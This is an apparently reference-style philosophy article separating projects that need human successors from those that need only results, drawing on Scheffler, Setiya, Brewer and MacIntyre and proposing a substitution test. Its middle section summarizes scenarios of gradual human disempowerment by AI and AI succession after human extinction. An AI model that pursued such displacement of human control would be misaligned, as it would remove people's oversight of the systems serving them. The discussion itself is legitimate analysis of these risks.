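# Projects That Need Human Successors and Projects That Need Only Their Results

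## What is the difference between needing successors and needing results?

People often work for things they will not live to see, and they count on others to carry the work forward. Some projects, such as the search for a cure for a disease, can be finished, while others, such as a craft tradition, are never complete and have to be kept up. This difference mattered little in practice while humans did all the work, but it matters more if AI systems might do it instead. An AI system that finds a cure has achieved the purpose of the search, but one that makes a craft's products may have done nothing to keep the tradition going.

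A researcher looking for a cure for cancer and a master brewer with two apprentices both expect to die with work undone, but they need different things from the future. The researcher needs someone or something to find the cure, and patients who are alive to receive it. She may hope that her own students find it first, and it may sting if a rival laboratory does, but the patients recover either way. The brewer wants people to have good beer, and she also wants people to brew it. If her apprentices leave for other jobs and a factory supplies the town with beer that nobody can tell from hers, the drinkers lose nothing, but the brewing she wanted others to continue still ends.

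Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, uses brewing to suggest that the wish for successors is more than sentimental. He finds it easy to picture someone taking up brewing for the fun of experiment and the taste of the beer, but much harder to picture someone growing passionate about the craft without wanting future brewers to practice and enjoy it. He notes that hobbyists form groups to teach newcomers and try to keep younger members interested. This is armchair observation, though anyone who has belonged to a club can check it. Altshuler adds that a beginner's enjoyment deepens over time into a commitment, which is more vulnerable because it includes a hope about other people.

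A *result project* is one whose point is a state of affairs that would be as good whoever brought it about. A *practice project* is one whose point is, at least partly, that people go on doing the activity. These labels are this reference's own, not standard philosophical terms. The qualifier "at least partly" is needed because practice projects usually have products too. The brewer, for example, also cares how the beer tastes.

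Two further terms distinguish the people a project may need. *Successors* take up a project after its present participants, and they are human unless the text states otherwise. *Recipients* benefit from a project's results or form its audience, whether or not they take part. The two are easy to confuse. On Altshuler's account, the French existentialist Simone de Beauvoir held that every project reaches out to other people who may take it up. He illustrates her view with engineers who build bridges hoping others will use them, and rabbis who study and teach the Talmud hoping others will continue to do so. The engineers are hoping for recipients, while the rabbis are hoping for successors. A bridge serves its purpose if people cross it, even if none of them ever builds another, but Talmud study ends if it has admirers and no students.

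### Scheffler's two scenarios

Much of the recent philosophical discussion of what present projects need from the future starts from a thought experiment. In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) asked his audience at Berkeley to imagine that they would each live a normal life span, but that a giant asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He asked how knowing this now would affect the rest of their lives.

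The *doomsday scenario* doesn't shorten your own life, but Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to it for that reason. He thinks few would weigh the end of all love and creativity against the end of all torture to decide whether the news was good on balance. Most would feel what he calls, with deliberate understatement, profound dismay. As a result, they would see weaker reasons to continue many of their projects, would care less how those projects went, and might stop believing they were worthwhile.

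Scheffler's leading example is cancer research, which he considers vulnerable to an early end of the world for two reasons. First, even today's best research may be only a step toward a cure that comes at some unknown future time, if at all, and an early end makes it much less likely that anyone will find one. Second, a cure is valuable because it prevents death and suffering, so even one found tomorrow would help people for only a short time. Either reason is enough to put a project at risk. A city could finish a new water system next year, for example, but nearly all of its value would come from the decades of use that follow. Scheffler also counts a good deal of science and technology as vulnerable, along with political activism, institutional reform and environmental protection.

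Cancer researchers know that the main benefits of their work will probably come after they die, and they do it gladly. Their own deaths would not defeat the point of the project, but the deaths of everyone else would, and Scheffler finds this difference odd. He agrees that nobody sensible pursues a goal that cannot be achieved, but he thinks the difference still needs explaining.

The asteroid kills everyone you love, and horror at that prospect is so strong that it can hide any other reaction. Scheffler therefore borrows a second story from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which human beings have become infertile and no one has had a child for more than 25 years. In this *infertility scenario*, everyone now alive can have a full life, but no one will come after them. James describes a listless population and a British government that opens national porn shops because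 people are losing interest even in sex. Scheffler does not insist on the details, but he finds it plausible that apathy and despair would be widespread in such a world.

This leads him to the *afterlife conjecture*. He uses "afterlife", or *collective afterlife*, to mean the continued life of other human beings after one's own death. The conjecture is that people in an infertile world "would lose confidence in the value of many sorts of activities", would stop seeing reason to engage in many familiar pursuits, and would become emotionally detached from them.

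Scheffler's claim is a conjecture about people's attitudes, and he did no survey to test it. He concedes that guesses about how people would react to imagined disasters are of doubtful reliability and can't be verified. In his lectures, "we" means himself and whoever else shares his attitudes. He stipulates that the conjecture is true and asks what follows. Susan Wolf, who published a reply, thinks people should eventually "snap out of" the reaction he predicts.

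Little behavioral evidence bears on the conjecture, even loosely. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (2017) analyzed hundreds of millions of records from a test run of *ArcheAge*, an online role-playing game, up to the day that the test world ended. As the end approached, players largely stopped doing the things that make a character stronger, such as completing quests and gaining levels. This is very weak evidence about how people would respond to a real doomsday, because the players were about to lose their characters but had the rest of their lives ahead of them. Scheffler himself treats games as a special case because a hotel on a Monopoly board matters only inside the game, so its importance to the players never depended on the future of humanity. The *ArcheAge* players gave up efforts that could no longer benefit them, which resembles the cancer research example.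 The finding gives no reason to think that people would also lose heart in a tradition.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't establish what is valuable, because people in an infertile world might be wrong to lose confidence in their activities. Scheffler takes this possibility seriously for intellectual work. If a historian of the Bulgarian military abandoned his research on hearing the news, Scheffler sees some appeal both in saying that the research was as valuable as ever and in denying it. He finds it much less plausible that the search for a cancer cure would keep its value, or that efforts to secure the survival of a particular tradition would. So he is fairly confident that the researcher's work would lose its value, and that the brewer's would too if her aim is for her tradition to survive. He thinks some things would probably still matter, including friendship and relief from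 severe pain.

### Four kinds of threatened activity

Scheffler sorts the activities that humanity's end would most clearly threaten into four kinds:

1. Goal-oriented work, such as cancer research or new techniques for making buildings safe in earthquakes, because the end of the human race would thwart the goal.
2. Work for a future audience, including many creative projects, because its success tacitly depends on how people will receive it.
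3. The upkeep of traditions, together with other activities whose point is partly to sustain certain values and practices over time.
4. Work for the survival and flourishing of a particular nation or community.

All of these activities fail if people disappear, which is enough for Scheffler's purposes because he wants to show how much depends on the collective afterlife. He has less need to say what each activity depends on it *for*, and the activities differ in that respect.

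Goal-oriented work needs future people to benefit from its results, such as patients to receive a cancer cure or residents to live in a building that stays up. Cancer research, as Scheffler describes it, is a result project, because neither of his reasons for worrying about it requires a human scientist to make the discovery. If a laboratory staffed entirely by machines found the cure next year, the goal would no longer be distant and the benefits would be as large as before.

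Sustaining a tradition requires successors. Scheffler describes traditions as human practices whose organizing purpose is to preserve what people value beyond the life span of any one person or generation. A member of a tradition can do her share of this work, but she cannot complete it in advance, because a practice continues only if later people take part in it. Her work is a practice project, which needs successors, while goal-oriented work needs only results.

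Work for an audience and work for a community are harder to classify. A novelist needs readers, who are recipients, but she may also need later novelists, depending on what she thinks she is contributing to. A campaigner for a small nation needs its members to exist and do well, but doing well may include speaking their language and running their own affairs, which nobody else can do for them.

### AI-run succession, with people and without them

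Scheffler's two scenarios remove both the people who would have done the work and the people who would have benefited from it, so neither can show which group a given project relied on. Finding out requires a case in which the work continues without humans doing it.

He comes close to such a case in answering an objection. Perhaps the last generation would dread infertility only because nobody would be there to look after them in old age. Then suppose, Scheffler says, that preprogrammed robots provided the care. He finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. The robots in this example deliver a result, comfort in old age, and people mourn something else. (In a footnote he also considers whether a new species of nonhuman persons would make up for the loss, and doubts that it would seem just as good.)

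An *AI-run succession* extends the robots' role from nursing to nearly all the work of civilization, with AI systems taking over research, industry, administration and most art. It can take two forms.

In *succession with people*, human beings live on while AI systems do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this could happen without a coup or a malicious machine. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well in large part because they could not run without people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers, who are also their customers. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. If cheaper and better machines replace human labor and thought step by step, these institutions depend less on people, and any that try to keep relying on them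 are at a competitive disadvantage.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which the systems of society "may continue functioning but cease to depend on human participation". Labor's share of national income, which has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for over a century, would gradually fall toward zero, but people could still live well on capital income or government payments. Politicians would remain in office but rely on AI advice about what legislation to pass and how to write it. Human-oriented culture might flourish more than ever while becoming marginal, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to the present position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Human creators would work in niche markets or direct the work of AI systems.

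One mechanism in their account applies directly to the brewer. As people come to expect that machines will take over a task, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in human skill at it, and this can happen well before the machines are good enough. An apprenticeship is such an investment, so apprentices may stop coming while the master is still better than any machine.

Kulveit and colleagues do not expect the milder outcome to be stable. They fear that people without economic or political leverage will eventually lose the means to live, so they classify the process as an existential risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes this forecast. It criticizes the mechanisms in this family of gradual scenarios and takes Kulveit and colleagues' version as one of its two main targets. The idea of succession with people requires only that the milder outcome be possible, however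 unlikely or short-lived.

In *succession without people*, AI systems carry on after humans are gone. Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work, including Nick Bostrom's image of a civilization that keeps growing after it has optimized away human consciousness, a "Disneyland with no children". They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI and go extinct as a result. He thought this would most likely happen through automating enough industries to sustain an economy without humans.

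Some writers have seen more than danger in such a future. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the suggestion that replacement by artificial successors could be desirable to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should protect it from extinction. In case that fails, they consider humanoid robots that would learn our salient characteristics by imitation and pass on what was valuable about us. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), such ideas have gradually gained momentum in recent years.

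Set beside Scheffler's scenarios, the two forms of succession differ in what they leave standing:

| Scenario | Does the work go on? | Are there human recipients? | Are there people who could be successors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday | Until thirty days after your death | Until then | Until then |
| Infertility | At most until the last generation dies | Only those already alive | Only those already alive |
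| Succession with people | Yes, AI systems do it | Yes | Yes, but the work does not require them |
| Succession without people | Yes, AI systems do it | No | No |

For the cancer researcher, succession with people is close to good news. If AI systems speed up the search, they ease Scheffler's worry about distant success, and his worry about benefits does not arise as long as there are patients who can get the treatment. She may lose her job and mind very much, but the patients still get their cure. Succession without people is as bad for her project as the asteroid, because even if the AI systems had a perfect cure for human cancer, there would be no people to give it to.

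Some people might have the time and money to spend ten years learning to brew, but nobody would need them to. The brewer's project survives only if some of them choose to learn anyway, no matter how good the beer is.

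## How can one tell which kind a project is?

The brewer and the cancer researcher are easy to sort because we were told their aims. Most projects come with no stated aim. Features that are easier to see, such as whether the work ever ends or whether it takes longer than a lifetime, matter but don't settle whether AI systems could take over a project without defeating its purpose.

### Work that ends and work that doesn't

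In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes making, which has an end other than itself, from doing, where good action is its own end. An architect, for example, works to bring a building into existence. Aristotle adds that someone who errs on purpose is better at a craft than someone who errs unintentionally, but worse in matters of virtue. A potter who spoils a pot on purpose still has her skill, but someone who is cruel on purpose is not being kind.

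Aristotle also ranks the two kinds of end in the opening chapter, which one English edition heads *In all he does man seeks same good as end or means*. When an activity has a result beyond itself, as shipbuilding has ships and medicine has health, he thinks the result is better than the activity. That fits result projects well, but it doesn't mean that building ships is worth nothing apart from the ships.

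Aristotle uses verb tenses to draw a related distinction in the *Metaphysics* (book Theta, chapter 6). Someone who is learning a thing has not yet learned it, but someone who is seeing has already seen. He calls learning and building processes, and contrasts them with activities such as seeing, thinking and living well, which are complete at every moment. He also lists walking as a process, even though anyone who is walking has already walked. Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, follows the scholar Aryeh Kosman in taking Aristotle to mean walking from one place to another. The passage is notoriously difficult, and Setiya grants that it may not be about the contrast he wants to draw.

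That contrast is between *telic* and *atelic* activities, from the Greek *telos*, a goal. A telic activity, such as walking home, writing an essay or buying a house, has a built-in endpoint. Going for a walk with no destination is atelic, as are spending time with friends and studying philosophy. People can stop these activities but can't complete them. A project can be telic even if nobody can reach its endpoint. Setiya counts squaring the circle as telic because it aims at completion.

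Whether a project is telic (has an endpoint) or atelic (has none) doesn't determine whether it is a result project or a practice project. Keeping a city's streets clean has no final state, yet residents lose nothing if machines do the sweeping. Learning French does have an endpoint, more or less, but a person who wants to learn it gets no closer when her phone can speak it fluently.

An onlooker can't tell which aim people have by watching them work. Setiya points out that a person can study Aristotle in order to write an essay or write an essay in order to study Aristotle. His other example is a group of friends building a matchstick model of Forbes Field, the old Pittsburgh ballpark. A machine that assembled the model overnight would help them if they wanted the model, but if they wanted an excuse to spend the winter together, they would have to find another one. They would need one because,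 as Setiya says, friends can't spend time together without spending it on something. Atelic aims, which have no end point, depend in this way on telic tasks, which do, so a machine that finishes every task can get in the way of an atelic aim.

### Who achieves the aim, and how long it takes

Sweeping streets and learning French differ in whether the aim includes who achieves it. Philosophers call an aim *agent-neutral* if someone can state it in full without referring back to the person who has it, as with "that the streets be clean", and *agent-relative* if not, as with "that I speak French". Setiya, quoted in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, counts parenting among the activities with no built-in endpoint. Street sweeping has no built-in endpoint either, but a parent who wants to raise her own children has a complaint if someone more competent takes over, while residents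 who want clean streets don't.

The brewer complicates this. Her wish that people go on brewing is strictly agent-neutral, since anyone could share it in the same words, but it still rules out machines. Practice projects therefore differ in how narrowly they restrict who does the work. One choir member may want to sing herself, another may want their village to sing, and a third may only want human beings to be singing somewhere. A good choir in the next valley would satisfy only the third, and an AI system that produces choral music would satisfy none of them. For the question of AI-run succession, then, even the third member's aim is enough to make a practice project.

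Such aims are hard to state. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Retrieval of Ethics*, a review of a book by the philosopher Talbot Brewer, cites Thomas Nagel's point that it is both necessary and hard to describe the value of doing something without reducing it to the value of its happening. A singer who wanted only for human singing to occur could stay at home and pay two other villages to sing. This would double the singing, but most singers would think it missed something.

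How long a project takes doesn't determine whether humans must finish it. Cancer research may outlast everyone now working on it, but patients will recover no matter who completes it. Only the learner can do the work of learning French, even though it fits easily into one lifetime. Long projects do make people notice that they depend on others, because anyone who can't finish a job has to think about who will.

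Some activities that only people can do need no future. In Setiya's account, someone out for a walk is already achieving her aim while she walks. Similarly, a soprano who wants only to sing with her friends on Thursdays gets what she wants every Thursday, and her aim has not failed if the choir disbands after her death. She needs fellow singers but no successors. An old tenor who wants people to sing the village carols in a hundred years does need successors.

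### Aims that become clear only by taking part

The participants discussed so far have known what they wanted, but Brewer thinks that in many of the most fulfilling activities people don't, at least not at first. He calls these *dialectical activities*, whose value "must be progressively clarified via engagement in the activity itself". His examples include friendship, love, conversation, free inquiry, and creating and appreciating art. He takes the structure from early Christian writers such as Augustine and Gregory of Nyssa, who described a longing for a God who always exceeds what the believer has so far understood, but he argues that it doesn't depend on the theology. A beginner in philosophy is drawn to it but can't say what is good about it. Her first clumsy attempts teach her something about what doing it well involves, so her next attempts are better and teach her more.

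Such an aim is hard to hand over. To give a job to a contractor or an AI system, somebody has to say what would count as having done it. The beginner can't, and any specification she wrote on her first day would fix standards she would outgrow within a few years. A veteran could write a better one, but only because she had done the work, and on Brewer's account hers would be provisional too.

The beginner could try to get around this by specifying her aim indirectly, asking an AI system for whatever she would have come to value after ten years of philosophy. But even if it guessed perfectly and gave her a superb essay, she would be badly placed to see what is good about it, because she hasn't spent those ten years. In *Talbot Brewer Responds*, Brewer (2011) holds that the aim of theoretical reflection is an "actualized understanding of the world and our place in it". He contrasts this with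 knowledge of propositions, which can be trivial even in large quantities. If he is right, the beginner wanted to become someone who understands, and no result she is given can do that for her. This objection is stronger than the difficulty of specifying the aim, because AI systems may get much better at guessing what people would come to want.

Brewer holds that a desire to philosophize is directed at the activity itself, much as love is directed at a person, and not at a state of affairs to be brought about. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions how such a desire could ever be fulfilled or thwarted. People who love philosophy also have ordinary goals, such as writing a paper on some topic, which they either write or don't. She suggests treating the paper as one limited way of realizing the larger ideal. That seems right, and it means that people can succeed or fail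 at parts of a project whose overall aim stays unclear.

In *Dialectical Activity, Ritual, and Value*, Cordner (2014) objects that Brewer can't adequately account for ritual, which deepens people's presence to the world and to one another. Villagers who sing the same carols every Christmas may not be discovering anything, but they would still object to being replaced. So an activity can depend on its participants without being dialectical. It can also be dialectical without needing successors. Friendship is dialectical, but nobody expects strangers to carry on a friendship after both friends have died.

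### The substitution test

Since the visible features of the work don't settle the question, the remaining option is to vary who does it and see what happens to the aim. The *substitution test* treats a project's success as depending on four variables: the outcome, who produces it, who receives it, and whether it continues. It works as follows:

1. Choose one participant and write down what she wants from the project, definitely enough that she could tell success from failure.
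2. Describe the project as it would be if it went well, with an entry for each of the four variables. Describe the outcome without naming its producer. "Music in church on Sundays" will do, but "villagers singing in church on Sundays" has the answer built in.
3. Change one variable and hold the other three fixed. Ask whether the project has succeeded by the aim in step 1, which is a different question from whether the change would be welcome.
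4. Restore that variable and change the next.
5. Change several variables together to match a scenario. Succession with people replaces the producers. Succession without people also removes the recipients and anyone who might have continued the activity.

A project is a result project for a participant if her aim could still be met with a different producer, and a practice project if it could not. Changing one variable at a time shows which ones her aim depends on, something Scheffler's scenarios could not show.

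The table shows the test's results for smallpox eradication, a cathedral built over generations, and the village choir. These results depend on the assumption that eradication is meant to free people from a disease and that the choir exists so that villagers can sing together. The cathedral has two aims, because some of its builders want a place of worship and others see the building work itself as an act of devotion.

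| What changes | Smallpox eradication | Cathedral | Village choir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: it is worse than planned | Fails if the virus still spreads | Partly succeeds, since people can worship in an unfinished church | Usually succeeds, since flat singing is still singing together |
| Producer: AI systems do the work | Succeeds | Succeeds as a place of worship, fails as the builders' devotion | Fails |
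| Recipients: nobody benefits or listens | Fails | Fails as a place of worship, may succeed as devotion | Can succeed, since singers can do without an audience |
| Continuation: people stop the activity | Succeeds once the virus is gone | Succeeds if only the building work stops, fails if worship stops | Fails for members who want it to last |
| Succession with people | Succeeds | Succeeds if people worship there, but the devotion ends unless some of them choose to build | Succeeds only if villagers choose to sing |
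| Succession without people | Fails, although nobody has smallpox | Fails as a place of worship, and the builders' devotion has ended | Fails |

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and countries stopped vaccinating the general public against it. Vaccinators lost that work, but no sensible person counted the loss against the campaign. The campaign would have succeeded just as well if robots had given every injection.

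A result project can do without human workers and still need human recipients. The campaign to eradicate smallpox, for example, was for people who would go on living without the disease. Smallpox infects only humans, so human extinction, as in Scheffler's asteroid scenario, would get rid of it as thoroughly as vaccination did, but would not achieve the campaign's purpose. When someone says that AI systems could finish humanity's work after humanity is gone, it is fair to ask who would receive the results.

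The choir, by contrast, needs people to do the singing, but when the singers rehearse in an empty church, nobody else needs to hear it.

Receiving a project's result can also take work, as the cathedral shows. A child can sleep through a vaccination and still become immune, but worship requires people to take part. Even if machines could put up the whole building in a year, the project would still depend on people coming in to worship, which the machines can't do for them. Similarly, a library is no use to a town where nobody reads.

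Cologne Cathedral is nearly a real trial of the test. Masons began it in 1248 and stopped in the sixteenth century with the towers unfinished. Major work did not resume until 1842, and builders completed it in 1880 with the help of a surviving medieval drawing. The project succeeded very late as a place of worship, but it had failed long before as a work of devotion passed from one generation of masons to the next, and completing the towers did not undo that failure.

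### When participants want different things

A medieval mason may have had a further aim that fits neither description. Altshuler discusses the political thinker Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1961 that everyone from peasants to the builders of cities tries to outlast death through what they leave behind. At worst, in Morgenthau's view, they have the satisfaction of living on anonymously in what they made. A mason with this hope needs his stonework to stand, and perhaps needs people to keep using it, but he doesn't need later masons. He could have worked for forty years beside a man who cared only that their sons learned the trade.

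The same thing happens in the choir. Suppose the vicar wants good music at services, the soprano wants Thursday rehearsals with her friends, and the tenor wants the carols to survive. The parish then installs an AI system that provides excellent choral music. The vicar has what he wanted. The soprano has lost a reason to rehearse, though she and her friends could still sing in the pub. The tenor's hopes depend on whether any teenagers still want to join a choir that the church no longer needs.

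The test applies to one aim at a time, so it would be a mistake to average these into one verdict on the choir. When participants want different things, a change can complete the project for some of them and end it for others. There may be no fact about which aim is the choir's. If the members have to decide, for example because the parish wants its rehearsal room back, what they do is a better guide than the choir's constitution. If singers move to the pub, supplying the church with music was not their main reason for taking part.

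Altshuler suggests that people may be interested in perfecting recipes or brewing techniques because they want to leave future people something they can use, and also that people join traditions for the comfort of belonging to something that will outlast them. One brewer may have both motives. To find out how much each matters to her, one can ask whether she would prefer a factory that makes her best beer forever or three apprentices who make a slightly worse one. Similarly, the tenor could choose between a superb choir that ends with him and a mediocre one full of fifteen-year-olds. Most people would want to know how much worse the beer was, which means that neither aim simply overrides the other.

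Setiya gives a reason to expect such answers. He recommends investing more in atelic ends as a cure for the midlife crisis, but he doesn't conclude that completed tasks are mere means, or that their value is always smaller. (He is tempted to say, "with some anxiety and much self-doubt", that an ideal life would treat them purely as means.) A person can want to work on a problem and, separately, want it solved.

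### Does the test only collect intuitions?

A skeptic might object that the test only records how people feel about imaginary machines, and Scheffler's caution about his own scenarios applies here too. The objection is strongest against step 1, which relies most on intuition because somebody has to say what she wants. People often get that wrong, especially about situations they have never faced. They can also redescribe an aim afterward to get the result they want. But once the vicar's aim is written down, it takes no special intuition to see that an AI system can meet it.

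How people act and feel is evidence too, alongside their answers. Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from merely believing that it is valuable. Someone who values it is also liable to certain emotions about it and treats facts about it as reasons for acting. If a choir says it wants to last, but spends its money on recording equipment and has not taught a child to sing in twenty years, its conduct is probably more reliable evidence than its words. It also helps to notice what disappoints people and what doesn't. A cancer researcher who was glad that a rival had found the cure, and a tenor who was miserable at a flawless concert because everyone on stage was over seventy, would both have revealed something that a questionnaire might miss.

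Brewer's account raises the harder problem of whose answers should count. If taking part teaches people what an activity is for, a newcomer may wrongly think that a machine could replace it, and the veterans' opinion should carry more weight. But the veterans also have the most to lose. A master brewer who insists that only people can really brew may not know whether she is seeing something that outsiders can't or protecting her life's work.

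One partial check is to imagine replacing machines with people. Machines already sort most mail. If a town gave the job back to human clerks and letters arrived no sooner, some people might be glad of the jobs, but nobody would say the mail worked better. If a village that had only ever had recorded music formed a choir, many people would think it had gained something, even if the recordings were more in tune.

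## What does a practice give people besides its products?

It is hard to say exactly what a village gains by forming a choir. The singers may mention friendship or the pleasure of a difficult piece, but a skeptic can answer that they could find both elsewhere. The Scottish-born philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025) offered a way to describe what they could find only in the choir. In *After Virtue* (1981), he wanted to explain what a virtue is, so he needed an account of the activities in which people exercise virtues. That account is in chapter 14, part of which also appeared as a journal article, *The Nature of the Virtues*.

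### MacIntyre's definition

MacIntyre defines a *practice* in one long sentence, which has four parts:

1. A practice is a "coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative human activity". A private routine doesn't qualify, however elaborate. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) takes the cooperation to mean that people have to negotiate the activity's goods, standards and procedures with one another.
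2. Through the activity, people realize goods that are internal to it. MacIntyre explains these with a story about chess.
3. They realize these goods while trying to meet standards of excellence that suit the activity and partly define it. Someone who pushes chess pieces around without caring what makes a move good is hardly playing chess.
4. As a result, people become capable of greater excellence, and their ideas about what the activity is for develop too.

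On this definition, chess, football, architecture and farming are practices, but tic-tac-toe, throwing a football skillfully, bricklaying and planting turnips are not. MacIntyre lists these examples with little comment, but the fourth part of the definition explains most of them. People who plant turnips may get faster at it, but their goal stays the same. Architects have repeatedly changed their minds about what a good building is, and each change gave later architects something new to attempt. MacIntyre adds that a practice always uses technical skills but is never just a set of them.

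MacIntyre counts architecture as a practice but not bricklaying, and bricklayers might reasonably disagree. He holds that only people with experience of an activity can judge its internal goods, and *Practices and Their Appeal* points out that this makes any list of practices open to dispute. The contrast is still useful, even if he misclassified some trades. Architects can carry on much as before if a machine lays the bricks, but it is less clear what they have left to do if a machine designs the building.

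A practice is an activity, whereas a practice project is a person's aim, so someone can take part in a practice without having a practice project, for example to earn money.

### The child who plays for candy

MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a bright seven-year-old who has no wish to learn but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and the same again for winning, and promises to play so that winning will be difficult but not impossible. The child plays to win, but as long as candy is his only reason, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that in time the child will find other reasons to play, in the particular kinds of analysis, imagination and competition that chess involves, and will want to excel at whatever the game demands, so that by cheating he would defeat only himself.

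The candy is an *external good*, as are money, prestige and status for adults. Social circumstances happen to attach these goods to chess, and there are always other ways to get them. People can get *internal goods* only by playing chess or another game of that kind. MacIntyre calls them internal because people can specify them only in terms of the game and can recognize them only by taking part.

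The two kinds of good also differ in who benefits. An external good belongs to somebody, and typically the more one person has, the less there is for others. MacIntyre thinks that achieving internal goods benefits everyone in the practice, as when J. M. W. Turner transformed the painting of the sea or W. G. Grace advanced the art of batting in cricket. He still considers external goods genuine goods, and says that nobody can despise them altogether without some hypocrisy.

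Now suppose the child has a phone under the table running a chess program. In the first month the phone is ideal, since it wins him the extra candy every week with no effort. Once he wants to play chess, the phone gives him nothing he wants, although neither the phone nor the candy has changed.

The University of Edinburgh blog post *Missing the point?* (2026) applies this reasoning to students. A student who relies uncritically on generative AI may still get credentials and recognition, but she misses the intellectual formation and judgment that the work was supposed to bring. The post counts this as an ethical cost as well as an academic one, because practices call for the same virtues as a good life. It doesn't measure what happens to students, and its argument is easiest to accept for a student who already cares about her subject. If MacIntyre is right, a student who came only for the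 degree is losing something he can't yet recognize, like the child in his first month.

He is therefore unlikely to complain, so relying on people's preferences to keep practices alive is risky. People who have never brewed beer don't miss brewing. If AI systems take over an activity before the next generation has learned it, demand for the human version could disappear without anyone feeling worse off.

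### What a portrait painter gains

MacIntyre's fullest example is portrait painting in Western Europe from the late Middle Ages to the eighteenth century. A successful painter could win external goods such as fame, money and sometimes influence at court. He could also help work out what a portrait might do. In MacIntyre's account, the face in medieval paintings of saints was an icon, and nobody asked whether it looked like the real St. Peter. Some Flemish and German painters of the fifteenth century then painted recognizable individuals, with heavy eyelids and lines around the mouth. Rembrandt combined the two in naturalistic portraits that were also icons of a new kind, and by then painters had learned to show a face as the one its owner deserved.

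MacIntyre finds two sorts of internal good in this history. One is excellence, both in the painter's performance and in the portrait itself. The other is "the good of a certain kind of life", which an artist discovers in trying to carry the work forward, whether painting fills his whole life or only a small part of it. Only painters, and people willing to learn systematically what painters can teach, are competent to judge either good.

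Suppose an AI system produces a portrait of your grandmother as good as any a living painter could have made. The system can't provide the second good, the painter's life, because a person has to live it, although a patient AI tutor might help more people do so. It is harder to say whether the system provides excellence, because MacIntyre uses that heading for both the performance and the portrait, and here the portrait is excellent but no painter has performed well.

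MacIntyre gives two reasons for calling a good internal, and neither rules this out. People would still need the vocabulary of painting to say what was good about the portrait, and a trained eye to see it. Trained judges also may not be able to tell the difference. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a test by the novelist Vauhini Vara. She had an AI model generate passages of her unpublished novel, then sent two of these and two of her own to seven readers who knew her work intimately. None identified more than half correctly, and a novelist who had workshopped with her since college got all four wrong. A test with seven readers and four excerpts can't show that a machine could write the whole book, but it makes it harder to assume that insiders will always notice.

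People who buy a Rembrandt have always enjoyed its excellence without painting anything themselves, although MacIntyre says that people can get internal goods only through the practice. These buyers still needed someone else to have painted it, and AI may end that dependence.

MacIntyre's best defense is that excellence has to be understood historically. Rembrandt's portraits are great partly because of what earlier painters had and hadn't managed, so a system that produced more Rembrandts would add good pictures without advancing the art. That seems right, but the same argument applies to a human imitator, and it would fail if a system made something as new as Rembrandt's work was. Even then, the fourth part of the definition would still apply, since it concerns *human* powers and *human* ideas of what painting is for. A machine's portrait could extend those if painters studied it and then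 painted differently, but otherwise the practice would gain nothing from it, however good the portrait was.

An internal good, such as the excellence of a portrait, can be the object of a result project, so AI may be able to supply more than external goods. A patron who wants there to be excellent portraits, whoever paints them, could get what he wants from AI, but a woman who wants to spend her life painting could not. The patron's case would fail if, as some theories of art hold, the artist's act is part of the work, because a machine's portrait could not then be excellent in the same way.

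In some practices the product is the performance. Beadle (2008), in *Why Business Cannot Be a Practice*, argues that the effort and risk of a triple somersault on the trapeze make sense only within that kind of artistic display. A machine could throw a dummy through three turns reliably every night, but the audience would have no reason to feel suspense.

### Two fishing crews

Most people's work is less glamorous than painting or the trapeze. MacIntyre's 1994 essay "A Partial Response to My Critics" compares two fishing crews. The first is organized to make as much money as possible from selling fish. Its members work for the pay, and if it drops too low they have every reason to leave for another crew or another trade. The members of the second crew may also have joined for a wage or a share of the catch, but they have learned from their crewmates to care about fishing well and playing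 their part. Each knows that his life may depend on someone else's courage. Their concern for one another extends to their families and often to the whole village, and they will put up with bad catches and low prices for as long as they can.

If automated boats replace the first crew, buyers still get fish and the owners probably make more money. The crew members lose their wages, but another job at the same pay, or a government check, would make up for most of what they valued in the work. If automated boats replace the second crew, buyers do just as well, but a check would make up only for the crew's lost wages.

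The second crew could go on fishing for its own sake, but its standards developed around bringing home food people needed. If nobody needs the catch, the crew becomes something like a club. A club can have high standards too, but risking a crewmate's life for a hobby is harder to justify than risking it for a living. The danger is also a reason to automate, since a boat without a crew has nobody aboard to drown. A woman who has lost her husband at sea may be grateful for the village's support and still wish a machine had gone out instead.

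Pay also brings people in. *Moral education at work* points out that MacIntyre's fishermen join for the money and stay for the relationships, so people can come to appreciate a practice's internal goods without having looked for them. The candy did the same for the child. If nobody needs a wage from fishing, those who already love it may carry on, but a nineteen-year-old has little reason to get up at four in January to find out whether he would love it too.

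### How much of the work can people hand over?

Fishing crews already use engines, winches and sonar, and they are still fishing. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities* tries to identify which tasks people can safely give to AI. It separates *determinate* standards, such as spelling and citation format, which people can meet in only one way, from *indeterminate* standards, such as the quality of an argument, which they can meet in countless ways. It calls AI that handles the first kind "tool AI" and AI that handles the second "substitutive AI", and argues that only substitutive AI threatens what people get from a practice. Having AI write a first draft counts as substitution even if a person then edits it, because the AI has already made the main choices.

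The post also proposes the Hidden-Output Test, in which someone hides your work as soon as it is finished and asks how you tried to meet each indeterminate standard in it. You can answer for an essay you wrote by describing the choices you made, but you can't do this for one an AI system wrote.

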